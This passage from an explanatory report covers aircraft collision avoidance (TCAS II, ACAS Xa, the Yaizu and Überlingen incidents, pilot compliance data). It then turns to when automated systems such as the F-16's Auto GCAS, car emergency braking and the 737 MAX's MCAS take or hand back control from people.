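| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nmi | 800 ft | 700 ft |

A traffic advisory is a warning. The pilots hear "Traffic, traffic", look for the other aircraft and prepare for an order, but they must not manoeuvre yet. Most traffic advisories lead to nothing further.

A resolution advisory is a command. To choose its direction, the system calculates where the aircraft would be at closest approach if it climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the direction that leaves the larger gap, though it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It then chooses the mildest command that achieves the gap in the table, which may be just "Level off".

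Pilots have five seconds to start responding to a collision alert, and should then accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity. From level flight, the aircraft reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute after another 3.1 seconds. If the alert comes 35 seconds before closest approach, the aircraft will have moved about 710 feet vertically by then. Each further second of delay reduces this distance by 25 feet.

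If both aircraft have the system, their advisories must be compatible. The aircraft that detects the conflict first chooses a direction and sends the other a restriction such as "do not pass above". The other then chooses the opposite direction. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a fixed identification number, changes its advisory. EUROCONTROL calls "coordination" a misleading word for this, because the aircraft only announce the directions they have chosen and do not negotiate.

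The system reassesses the situation every second. If the gap will be too small, it can increase the ordered rate to 2,500 feet per minute, and the pilots then have only 2.5 seconds to respond. If the other aircraft's movement makes the order ineffective, the system can reverse it. A pilot who was told to climb then hears "Descend, descend NOW". A reversal comes at least five seconds after the first advisory. Normally only the aircraft with the lower address can start one, and the other aircraft's system must then reverse as well. Once the danger has passed, the pilots hear "Clear of conflict" and return to their clearance.

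### What ACAS Xa changes

TCAS II compares each situation with fixed thresholds. Its intended replacement, ACAS Xa, uses a table that engineers calculated in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move. Every second, ACAS Xa estimates about 10 million possible future states of the two aircraft. It gives each possible action, including no alert at all, a penalty that reflects both the risk of collision and the disruption an alert would cause, and selects the action with the lowest penalty. This reasoning resembles that behind the rule for doubtful warnings, p > F/(F + eL).

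ACAS Xa can also use the positions that other aircraft broadcast, but only after checking them against the replies to its own queries. It ignores any broadcast that fails the check, which protects against false positions. In a simulation based on US radar tracks, its alerts came on average within three seconds of those from TCAS II, and were generally earlier in dangerous encounters and later in harmless ones.

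Pilots respond to ACAS Xa as they do to TCAS II, and an aircraft with one system can coordinate with an aircraft that has the other. Like TCAS II, ACAS Xa gives no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet.

### Yaizu and Überlingen

On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 was climbing near the Japanese city of Yaizu while a DC-10 cruised at 37,000 feet. A controller had cleared the 747 to 39,000 feet without realising that the two paths would cross (EUROCONTROL, *Near collision over Yaizu*, 2022). When the aircraft were about 10 nautical miles apart, the controller noticed the conflict and told the 747's crew to descend. At the same moment, the collision avoidance systems instructed the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend.

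The DC-10's crew followed the advisory and the 747's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's contrail, judged that descending would avoid a collision, and believed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account. The DC-10's advisory strengthened after 15 seconds and the 747's after 31. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew steepened their descent. The two aircraft, with 677 people on board, passed an estimated 130 feet apart. The sudden manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747.

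Investigators calculated that the 747 would have been at 37,800 feet at closest approach if its crew had followed the advisory. It was actually at 35,700 feet. They also found that pilots at such speeds and heights can hardly judge another aircraft's movement by eye until it is very close.

Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, a similar conflict of orders killed 71 people. A Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths. The controller, in Zurich, was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would normally have shown the conflict on the controller's screen. The German investigators' report gives this sequence:

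| Local time | Seconds to collision | Tupolev 154 | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:34:42 | 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 23:34:49 | 43 | Controller orders a descent to 35,000 ft | |
| 23:34:56 | 36 | Advisory to climb, but the crew descends | Advisory to descend, which the crew follows |
| 23:35:03 | 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 23:35:10 | 22 | | Advisory to descend faster |
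| 23:35:19 | 13 | | Crew tells the controller about the advisory |
| 23:35:24 | 8 | Advisory to climb faster | |
| 23:35:32 | 0 | Collision at about 34,900 ft | Collision at about 34,900 ft |

The controller's order reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the advisory, so the crew were already committed to descending when they heard "Climb". One of them pointed out the contradiction, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about the contradiction, because the 757's crew did not report their own advisory until 23 seconds after receiving it. By then the controller was dealing with another aircraft and missed the report.

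In both cases, the two systems issued matching advisories, but neither reversed its order when both aircraft descended together. EUROCONTROL says the version involved at Yaizu could not reverse an order in that situation. Version 7.1, now mandatory in Europe, can do so. If the two aircraft are descending or climbing together with little height between them, it can also set aside the rule that only the aircraft with the lower address may start a reversal.

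### The rule for conflicting orders

A kind of precedence rule already existed, but many pilots could have missed it. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter that the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, sent to governments eight weeks after Überlingen, collects the texts then in force. The general rules of the air left the captain responsible for whatever action would "best avert a collision". A technical annex advised against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. Only the training objectives that ICAO had circulated in 1997 dealt directly with contradictory orders, and they said that the pilot should follow the advisory.

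Controllers had a clearer rule. Once a pilot reported a manoeuvre in response to an advisory, the controller was not to try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reported returning to the clearance. The rule would have helped neither crew, because the controller's order came at the same time as the advisory at Yaizu and before it at Überlingen.

The Japanese investigators found that ICAO's rules were not clear enough, and the German investigators found that the rules of ICAO, national authorities and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO then amended its rules to require pilots to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Even then, pilots must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

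Under the current procedure, the pilot says the call sign and "TCAS RA", and the controller answers "Roger". The controller is then no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from the others in the encounter. Pilots do not report whether they are climbing or descending, because the direction may change. If the controller orders something different, the pilot answers "Unable, TCAS RA". The controller becomes responsible again after the pilot reports "Clear of conflict".

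Pilots respond to an impending stall, a collision with the ground or dangerous wind shear before they follow a resolution advisory. When a ground or wind shear warning sounds, the collision avoidance system withdraws any resolution advisory and issues no new one until ten seconds after the warning ends, so the pilots do not have to decide which of two cockpit commands to follow.

The controller still depends on a pilot finding time to report an advisory. Some countries now send advisories automatically to the controller's screen, but they can arrive several seconds late, after the advisory has changed, and ICAO has published no procedure for using them. EUROCONTROL therefore advises controllers who see two aircraft dangerously close, but have heard no report, to order turns instead of climbs or descents. Since resolution advisories from TCAS II and ACAS Xa direct only vertical movement, a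 turn does not directly contradict them. If the pilots cannot both turn and follow the advisory, they follow the advisory.

### Why the advisory takes precedence

The onboard system updates once a second, while a controller's radar updates every 4 to 10 seconds. Two airliners closing at 920 knots get 1 to 2.6 nautical miles nearer between radar updates. The onboard system also has its own altitude to the nearest foot, whereas the controller's equipment receives it in steps of 25 or 100 feet. The controller then has to notice the conflict, choose a solution, say it and listen to the pilot repeat it.

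Ground radar measures direction more accurately than the onboard system, and the controller knows where every aircraft in the area is supposed to go. Controllers worry that an aircraft following an advisory will run into a third one. EUROCONTROL accepts that this can happen, but advisories involving several threats make up less than 1% of the total, and the onboard system can handle them. A correctly flown advisory usually takes the aircraft no more than a few hundred feet from its cleared height.

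Better data alone would not justify the rule, because the controller's order can also be good. At Überlingen the Tupolev was at about 34,900 feet when it hit the 757. If the 757 had ignored its own advisory and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The planes collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed its advisory.

Only the onboard collision-avoidance systems give both crews coordinated orders. The controller at Überlingen told one aircraft to descend without knowing that the other was about to descend too. A crew that disregards a coordinated advisory can also leave the other aircraft worse off than if their own aircraft had no such system, because their system has already barred the other aircraft's system from choosing the direction that would now separate the two.

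On 18 April 2026, a controller's error put two aircraft in conflict at Nashville, and both crews followed their collision advisories. A controller had also made a mistake at Yaizu, but this time the two crews acted on the same source. One incident cannot show how much ICAO's rule contributed, but ICAO wrote the rule for cases like this.

### How often pilots follow the advisory

Pilots often respond late or weakly to resolution advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder reports each resolution advisory to radar stations, so the researchers could compare the advisory with what the aircraft did.

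The analysis covered 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since pilots cannot be expected to complete a response to a shorter one. For 144 of these, the transponder message did not contain enough detail to judge the response. The rest were judged by the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, a criterion taken from guidance by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA. By that test, pilots had followed only 38% of them.

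The same test classified 34% of the responses as opposite to the order. Most of these crews probably did not do what the Tupolev's crew did, so the figure is less alarming than it may seem. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a magazine article on the first results, Drozdowski and Michalski (2021) explained the opposite responses to "Level off" as pilots increasing their vertical speed, but the later study does not support that explanation.

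Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the pilots hear "Level off". They take the permitted five seconds to react, then slow the climb at a quarter of g, which reduces it by about 1,450 feet per minute over the next three seconds. At eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at 650 feet per minute, and the test can count this as an opposite response even though the pilots are doing exactly what the rules ask. In the level-off cases that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, the average vertical speed at the start was above 2,100 feet per minute.

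They therefore tried a second test, which measures how the vertical speed has changed since the advisory and allows for reaction time and limited acceleration.

| Response after 8 seconds | Test of vertical speed | Test of change in vertical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

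Among 759 advisories to level off, the second test found only one clear change in the wrong direction. However, this test can make a response look safer than it was. If a descending crew is ordered to climb and keeps descending, the second test records "no response" and the first records "opposite", although the danger is the same. Of 53 descending crews ordered to climb, eight did not respond and one descended faster, so about one in six were still descending.

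At most about a third of crews complied with advisories to climb or descend by either test, and waiting 12 or 16 seconds before measuring did not raise the rate. Compliance was no better when the first advisory had failed. The system strengthened or reversed its advisory in 31 cases, and pilots followed the new one correctly in only 11.

Many pilots and controllers regard advisories as unnecessary. About two thirds of the advisories in the study were orders to level off, typically given to an aircraft climbing or descending fast towards a height 1,000 feet from another aircraft. The system's calculation does not include the height at which the pilots intend to stop. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, 1,500 feet below another, would reach the other aircraft's height in 30 seconds, which is inside the 35-second threshold, even though its pilots mean to level off in 10 seconds. At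 1,500 feet per minute, it would still be 40 seconds from the other aircraft's height when it reached its intended height. ICAO recommends climbing or descending no faster than this over the last 1,000 feet when other traffic is near.

Pilots cannot tell at the time whether such an advisory is needed. The other pilot might have misheard the assigned height, or the two crews might have been looking at different aircraft. But because these advisories usually prove unnecessary, pilots can easily treat them as optional, and the study suggests that some wait until they reach their cleared height before responding.

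Michalski and Drozdowski could not say why individual crews failed to comply, or which of their tests was more accurate. Radar gave them a position only every four seconds and no exact time for the advisory, and the tracking software sometimes estimated vertical speed wrongly. Recordings from the aircraft would settle the matter, but airlines seldom share them.

The study also could not measure how much danger the poor responses caused. In the closest encounters, crews who followed an order to descend passed an average of 407 feet from the other aircraft, based on only four cases, and those who did the opposite passed an average of 60 feet from it, based on only two. For orders to level off, the height difference had no clear relation to the response. To measure the effect, researchers would also need to know how far apart the aircraft would have been without an advisory.

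Some aircraft could not give their pilots an advisory on how to avoid a collision. In a 14-day sample of airline flights, the collision-avoidance system was set to give only traffic advisories on 0.6% and was not operating on 1.4%. Pilots have legitimate reasons for both, such as an engine failure or a permitted delay in repairs, but Michalski and Drozdowski believe many of the wrong settings were mistakes.

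### Washington and the lower limit

The precedence rule does not help when the system issues no resolution advisory. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport near Washington collided with a US Army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's collision alert system gave a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because the jet was already too low.

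TCAS II stops giving resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground, or 900 feet if the aircraft is descending. The limit is meant to keep pilots from flying into the ground or being distracted during a landing. Aircraft also often pass close to each other near busy airports, so many advisories there would be needless.

A climb might still have been possible so close to the ground. Just above the limit, the threshold for an order to climb is 15 seconds before impact. A jet descending at 700 feet per minute that got the order then and responded in the standard way would be about 280 feet higher at the predicted moment of impact than if it had continued its approach. This calculation shows that the limit gives up some possible vertical separation, but it does not show that lowering the limit would be safe, because it leaves out the other aircraft's movements and the traffic above.

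The NTSB reported in January 2026 that the Federal Aviation Administration had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on data about the risk. Controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's crew had accepted that responsibility but did not keep clear. They were also flying above the route's 200-foot limit, and the NTSB faulted the Army for not making its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners under a heavy workload. The limits of the alerting equipment on both aircraft also contributed to the accident.

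About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, which left little time to repeat the order if the crew missed it. The crew probably missed the words "pass behind the" because one of them was pressing the transmit button at that moment.

The NTSB also simulated the flights with both aircraft carrying ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The jet's pilots would have received an alert 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. These alerts do not prescribe a manoeuvre, so the pilots would not have had to choose between two orders. With almost a minute left, the jet's pilots could have asked the controller about the traffic or broken off the approach. The simulation cannot show whether they would have, especially since crews at that airport were used to having helicopters nearby.

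In December 2025, the US Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required aircraft to carry the equipment in airspace where they must already broadcast their positions. The bill fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support over cost and security. House committees had proposed their own bill, the ALERT Act, with different equipment requirements. The disagreement over equipment continued into late 2026.

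### Deciding in advance whose order to follow

The crews at Yaizu and Überlingen had under 40 seconds between the advisory and closest approach, with orders still coming in. They had no time to judge which source was better informed and no way to know what the other crew would decide. A rule therefore has to settle beforehand which instruction takes precedence, for everyone involved, including the controller whose order will be overridden. The 1997 training text would have given the Tupolev's crew the right answer, but having such a rule can be as dangerous as having none if only some crews have learned it.

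The tie-break between two transponder addresses is safe because both systems apply the same rule, even though the choice made by the system with the lower address is no more likely to be right. An arbitrary rule is good enough when the two choices are about equally good. When one party has fresher data or can coordinate both sides, it should take precedence, as the collision avoidance system does over the controller. By the same reasoning, the red lights at LaGuardia should have overruled the clearance to cross, because the lights depended on the aircraft's actual position and the clearance depended on a busy controller's memory of it.

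The better-informed party can also change during an encounter. The controller has the wider view several minutes ahead, when there is time to rearrange the traffic, but the onboard system has the better view in the last half minute. The aviation rule therefore gives the onboard system precedence from a definite event, the resolution advisory, until "Clear of conflict". An automated car that takes orders from a roadside unit needs a similar switch. The unit might direct the car through a junction but lose precedence as soon as the car's own sensors detect something within its stopping distance. If the car then leaves the unit's path, it should tell the unit at once, so that the unit does not direct other cars as if the first car had obeyed.

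## When a machine should take control without waiting for a person

Many pilots respond late or too weakly to a resolution advisory, but a fighter pilot who has fainted in a tight turn cannot respond at all. The machine must then act on its own to prevent the crash, but a machine with that power can also take control when nothing is wrong.

### The window for a takeover

An automatic takeover is too early if a competent operator would still have dealt with the danger, and too late if the manoeuvre can no longer avert it. In *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (2015), Suplisson explains how the US Air Force set both limits for the F-16 fighter.

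An automatic system that pulls an aircraft up to avoid the ground must start early enough to clear it, but not so early that pilots feel it is interfering. The latest possible start depends on the aircraft, and "time available" is the time left until the planned recovery manoeuvre would no longer clear the ground. Because the earliest acceptable start depends on the pilots, testers measured it in flight in 1997. Test pilots dived towards the ground and triggered an automatic pull-up at the lowest height they were comfortable with, working downwards in steps and rating their anxiety after each run. Based on their ratings, the earliest acceptable start was at 1.5 seconds of time available.

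Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. That is too little time for a pilot to react but enough for a computer.

Suppose a jet is in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. In a 5 g pull-up, gravity cancels roughly 1 g and the other 4 g bend the path upwards, in a curve of radius

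r = v²/(4g) = 1,020 metres

The jet loses r(1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres of height, as it pulls up to level flight. An alert pilot would have pulled up by 287 metres, and the system would take over between 217 and 162. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the jet loses 510 metres in the pull-up. An alarm at a fixed height of 500 metres would be too late in the steep dive and 3.6 seconds early in the shallow one. This is why the F-16's designers based the takeover on time rather than height, although the F-22's version uses a preset altitude.

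The window is harder to find for aircraft that cannot pull 5 g. With a 2 g pull-up, the jet in the shallow dive would need about 546 metres and would have to start four seconds earlier, when its pilot might still intend a different manoeuvre. Turning away from a mountain can allow a later start than climbing over it, so Suplisson worked out sideways escapes for large military aircraft. Nobody had yet measured when their pilots would consider a takeover premature. For light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, judge 4 to 10 seconds acceptable when the pilot is disoriented, based on limited flight tests.

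### How the F-16 system works

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation fix the aircraft's position on it. According to *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), the computer scans the map ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance to build a side view of the ground. It also keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a 5 g pull-up and a climb.

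When that path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer, the flight controls carry out the recovery. Just before they do, the pilot sees converging chevrons on the display and hears a sound. An upside-down F-16 rolls at about 180 degrees per second, so turning it upright takes about a second, or another 100 metres in the dive described above.

Once the flight path points above the terrain, the system announces "You got it!" and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can disable the system or pull harder than it does. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than with the automatic manoeuvre alone.

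### Why saving the aircraft comes third

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, a US Air Force account, gives the three requirements in order of priority:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | Never lose control of the aircraft, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or put either in danger |
| Do not interfere | Stay in the background during low flying, weapons use, air combat and close formation |
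| Prevent collisions | Manoeuvre automatically to avoid the ground |

Under the first requirement, the system does nothing if it cannot confirm that acting would help. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction for programmers, gives the example of a system that cannot verify the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank). Such a system has to switch itself off, because a pull-up in the wrong direction would fly the aircraft into the ground.

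The second ranks above the third because pilots switch off equipment that bothers them, and because needless pull-ups can disorient them. A system that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only 49% if half the pilots disabled it, so one that could prevent 90% and stayed on in every cockpit would prevent more. The Air Force had already learned this from six earlier F-16 systems that only gave warnings. Some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or turned them off, and Burns says the accident rate did not change.

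LeClair and colleagues express the first requirement as a risk ratio, the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose there would be 100 ground collisions without the system. If it is not capable of preventing 5 of them, fails to prevent 3 others and causes 2 new ones, the ratio is 10/100, or 0.1. The ratio counts all 10 equally, but they want much stricter limits on the collisions the system causes than on those it fails to prevent. A failure to clear the terrain may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours, while an activation that creates a collision risk may occur at most once in 100,000 hours of cruising flight, or once in 10,000 hours near airports.

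### Saves so far

The most recent count, in The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025), credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, 15 aircraft in all. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, also counts 12 F-16s, with 13 pilots aboard, in *Auto GCAS*. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. The F-22 figure is disputed because the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

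In 2006, a Pentagon working group on safety technology multiplied each fighter type's past crash rate by the flying it had left, and estimated that automatic systems would save 65 pilots and 100 aircraft across the F-16, F/A-18, F-22 and F-35A. For the F-16 alone, it expected them to save 11 pilots and 17 aircraft between 2011 and 2025, which is close to the 13 pilots and 12 aircraft recorded as saved since late 2014. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 ground-collision deaths.

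Unlike a count of saves, the accident record doesn't depend on a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. The FAA VAIL Project reports that in more than eight years of use, the F-16 system has had no accident of the kind it is meant to prevent. The Marine Corps has since certified a similar system for its older F/A-18s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install one on its newer ones.

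### Collision advisories on autopilot

Airbus offers a function that has the autopilot fly a resolution advisory. If the autopilot is engaged when the advisory comes, it adjusts the vertical speed as required while the crew monitors it. If a pilot is flying by hand, the flight director, a guidance cue on the main display, shows the correction. The crew can disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

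Airbus presents the autopilot function as a remedy for pilots' poor compliance with collision-avoidance advisories. The autopilot responds without the delay allowed for a pilot, which leaves more separation between aircraft. It also avoids pulling too hard, which can injure passengers or carry the aircraft towards other traffic.

These are reasons to expect better compliance, but they are not measurements of compliance in service. The best test would be to repeat Michalski and Drozdowski's radar comparison with and without the function. The function cannot help a crew whose collision avoidance equipment is set to give only traffic advisories.

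### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide much more evidence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, describe automatic emergency brakes that start one to two seconds before a predicted collision and brake at up to 1.5 g. They cite the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries among cars that had both a collision warning and automatic braking. A 2025 study by a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA counted all front-to-rear crashes and found a reduction of 52% for models from 2021 to 2023 and 46% for models from 2015 to 2017. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles was only 9%.

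A car can stop in time for a stationary obstacle if its stopping distance, v²/(2a), is no more than v × T, where T is the time to collision when the brakes engage. This simplifies to

v ≤ 2aT

With braking at 8 m/s², a system that starts braking one second before it would hit an obstacle can prevent collisions at up to 58 km/h, and one that starts two seconds before can do so at up to 115 km/h. If a wet road halves the braking, both speeds halve.

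The rules push manufacturers towards earlier braking. All new cars in the European Union have needed automatic braking for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. In the United States, a 2024 NHTSA rule requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, and their trade association challenged it in court.

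At 100 km/h, the brakes have to engage 1.74 seconds before the projected impact, almost a second before it becomes too late to swerve. The system must therefore act while an alert driver may still be about to steer. The F-16's rule of acting only after a competent operator would have acted does not work here, so designers have to choose between needless braking and more severe crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say manufacturers tune automatic braking systems for very few false activations, accepting that they miss more real hazards, because needless braking can cause a collision from behind. False activations still happen, and in April 2024 NHTSA widened an investigation to about three million Hondas after reports that some had braked with nothing in the way.

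### Braking gently earlier

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose braking sooner and more softly. Their system uses the safe following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but the rear car's braking builds up gradually, at a rate j, until it reaches a moderate maximum b. This takes T = b/j seconds, and the car's stopping distance is

d = v·T − j·T³/6 + (v − j·T²/2)²/(2b)

Braking starts when the gap between the cars is smaller than the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's. A false activation would barely jolt the driver or surprise the car behind, so the designers could accept more false activations in order to miss fewer real hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but the figure comes from an assumed failure rate of less than 1 in 100 dangerous situations, not from crash data.

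If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the rear car's braking builds at j = 2 m/s³ to a maximum of b = 4 m/s², the rear car needs 69 metres to stop. If the front car can stop in 25 metres, the system starts braking whenever the gap is under 44 metres, which the rear car covers in 2.2 seconds. Many drivers follow more closely than that in dense traffic, so the system would often slow them down when no crash was coming. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect most drivers not to mind, as with electronic stability control, and would let the rest turn the system off. The F-16's history suggests that this expectation should be tested before anyone relies on it.

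### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows what can go wrong when a machine takes control without waiting for a person. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX airliner to make the aircraft handle like older 737s when the nose was high. MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure the wing's angle to the airflow.

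On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS, an automatic flight-control program, pushed the nose down, the captain raised it again with the trim switches on the control column, and the cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

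Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. The limit applied to each activation but not to the total movement, so a crew that reversed only part of the movement each time ended up further nose-down.

Indonesia's investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, along with a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals and Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and counter an unwanted activation within a few seconds. The US NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested that assumption in simulators without the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

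After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration told crews to use two switches that cut power to the trim motor. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did this, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. Shortly before the crash, power to the motor was on again, and MCAS lowered the nose once more. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, while their US and French counterparts argued that the report should have said more about the crew's actions.

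The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares readings from both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It activates once for each high-nose event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### Conditions for taking control

The first requirement is that the machine's sensor data be cross-checked. The F-16 system has no sensors of its own, but it monitors the data it uses. LeClair and colleagues say such a system should go into standby when its position, altitude or airspeed data become unreliable. Going into standby gives up some protection, which is acceptable if the system's first priority is to do no harm.

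Limits on a machine's authority have to cover the total effect of its actions. The F-16 system can manoeuvre forcefully, but only briefly and ending in a climb, and a false activation usually leaves the aircraft higher. MCAS acted slowly, but it repeatedly pushed the aircraft towards the ground. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues keep the collision-avoidance software separate from the autopilot, so the autopilot's own limits apply to every command it receives, including a wrong one.

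An override should be a single familiar action that takes effect immediately and lasts. On the Lion Air flight, the familiar action stopped the system for only five seconds at a time. Pilots also need to know what they are overriding. LeClair and colleagues recommend a visual alert just before activation and an audible one when it starts. They also recommend keeping the terrain warning on if the pilot disconnects the system. GAMA (2023), a report by an association of aircraft manufacturers, lists pilot response time among the topics that need new design guidance under the 737 MAX recommendations.

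After a recovery, the pilot may still be unable to take control. The F-16 system hands back the aircraft after each climb, and if the pilot is still unconscious, a new dive can trigger another recovery. Repeated recoveries are safe because each one responds to a new prediction based on checked data, whereas MCAS kept responding to the same false reading. For a light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues consider leaving the autopilot engaged after the climb until the pilot disconnects it.

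Garmin's Autoland goes further and lands the aircraft. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded emergency use. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, the system took over a twin-engine Beechcraft near Denver in December 2025 after the cabin lost pressure. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and let it land while they stood ready to take back control.

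### Should the person ever be unable to override?

A disoriented pilot may feel sure that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving, and may cancel the manoeuvre that would save it. Blocking the override prevents this mistake, but also stops pilots from correcting a false activation. Suppose a system activates 1,000 times, and an aircraft crashes whenever a pilot cancels a correct activation or fails to correct a false one. If 990 activations are correct and pilots cancel 2% of them, about 20 aircraft crash. If pilots can rescue 9 of the 10 aircraft with false activations, blocking the override prevents 20 crashes and causes 9. If 50 activations are false and pilots can rescue the same share, blocking the override prevents 19 crashes and causes 45. Designers seldom know these rates before a system enters service, and Boeing's estimate of how pilots would respond was badly wrong.

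The F-16's record gives little reason to stop pilots from overriding the automatic pull-up. They have always been able to, and Popular Science reports that in two saves in 2020 the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it.

Blocking a single action is easier to justify than taking control entirely. Some airliners do not let the pilot raise the nose past a set angle, however hard the pilot pulls. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) requires that the pilot always be able to lower the nose with the normal controls, and that the limit not hinder an escape from wind shear. The pilot loses only the ability to make one specific error, though a faulty sensor could set the limit in the wrong place.

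The argument for completely blocking a person's control is strongest when someone else depends on the manoeuvre. AFRL's system for preventing collisions between fighters coordinates the two aircraft's escape manoeuvres by radio. One of its nine manoeuvres, "maintain", locks the controls until the danger has passed, because a pilot who turned could fly into the other aircraft's escape path.

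## Handing control to a person during an emergency

The F-16 system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is climbing and the danger is over. Many automated cars hand over control at the opposite moment, when they meet something they cannot deal with. Such a handover can prevent harm only if

T > H + M

where T is the time to collision, H is the time the person needs to notice the request, understand the situation and act, and M is the time the action itself uses up. For a car braking at a from speed v, M is v/(2a), or 1.25 seconds for the car in the earlier examples, which brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 metres per second. Those examples assumed that a warned driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, but one who has been reading may need much longer.

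### How long a takeover takes

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but rely on a driver as backup. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees. A 2019 meta-analysis they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The car in the example would need to warn the average driver 79 metres ahead and the slowest group more than 400 metres ahead.

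The review lists these average takeover times from two experiments:

| Situation | Drivers | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, light traffic, no other task | Younger | 2.6 s |
| Urgent, light traffic, phone conversation | Younger | 2.8 s |
| Urgent, heavy traffic, no other task | Younger | 3.5 s |
| Urgent, heavy traffic, phone conversation | Younger | 3.7 s |
| Not urgent, light traffic, reading | Younger | 3.6 s |
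| Not urgent, light traffic, reading | Older | 4.3 s |

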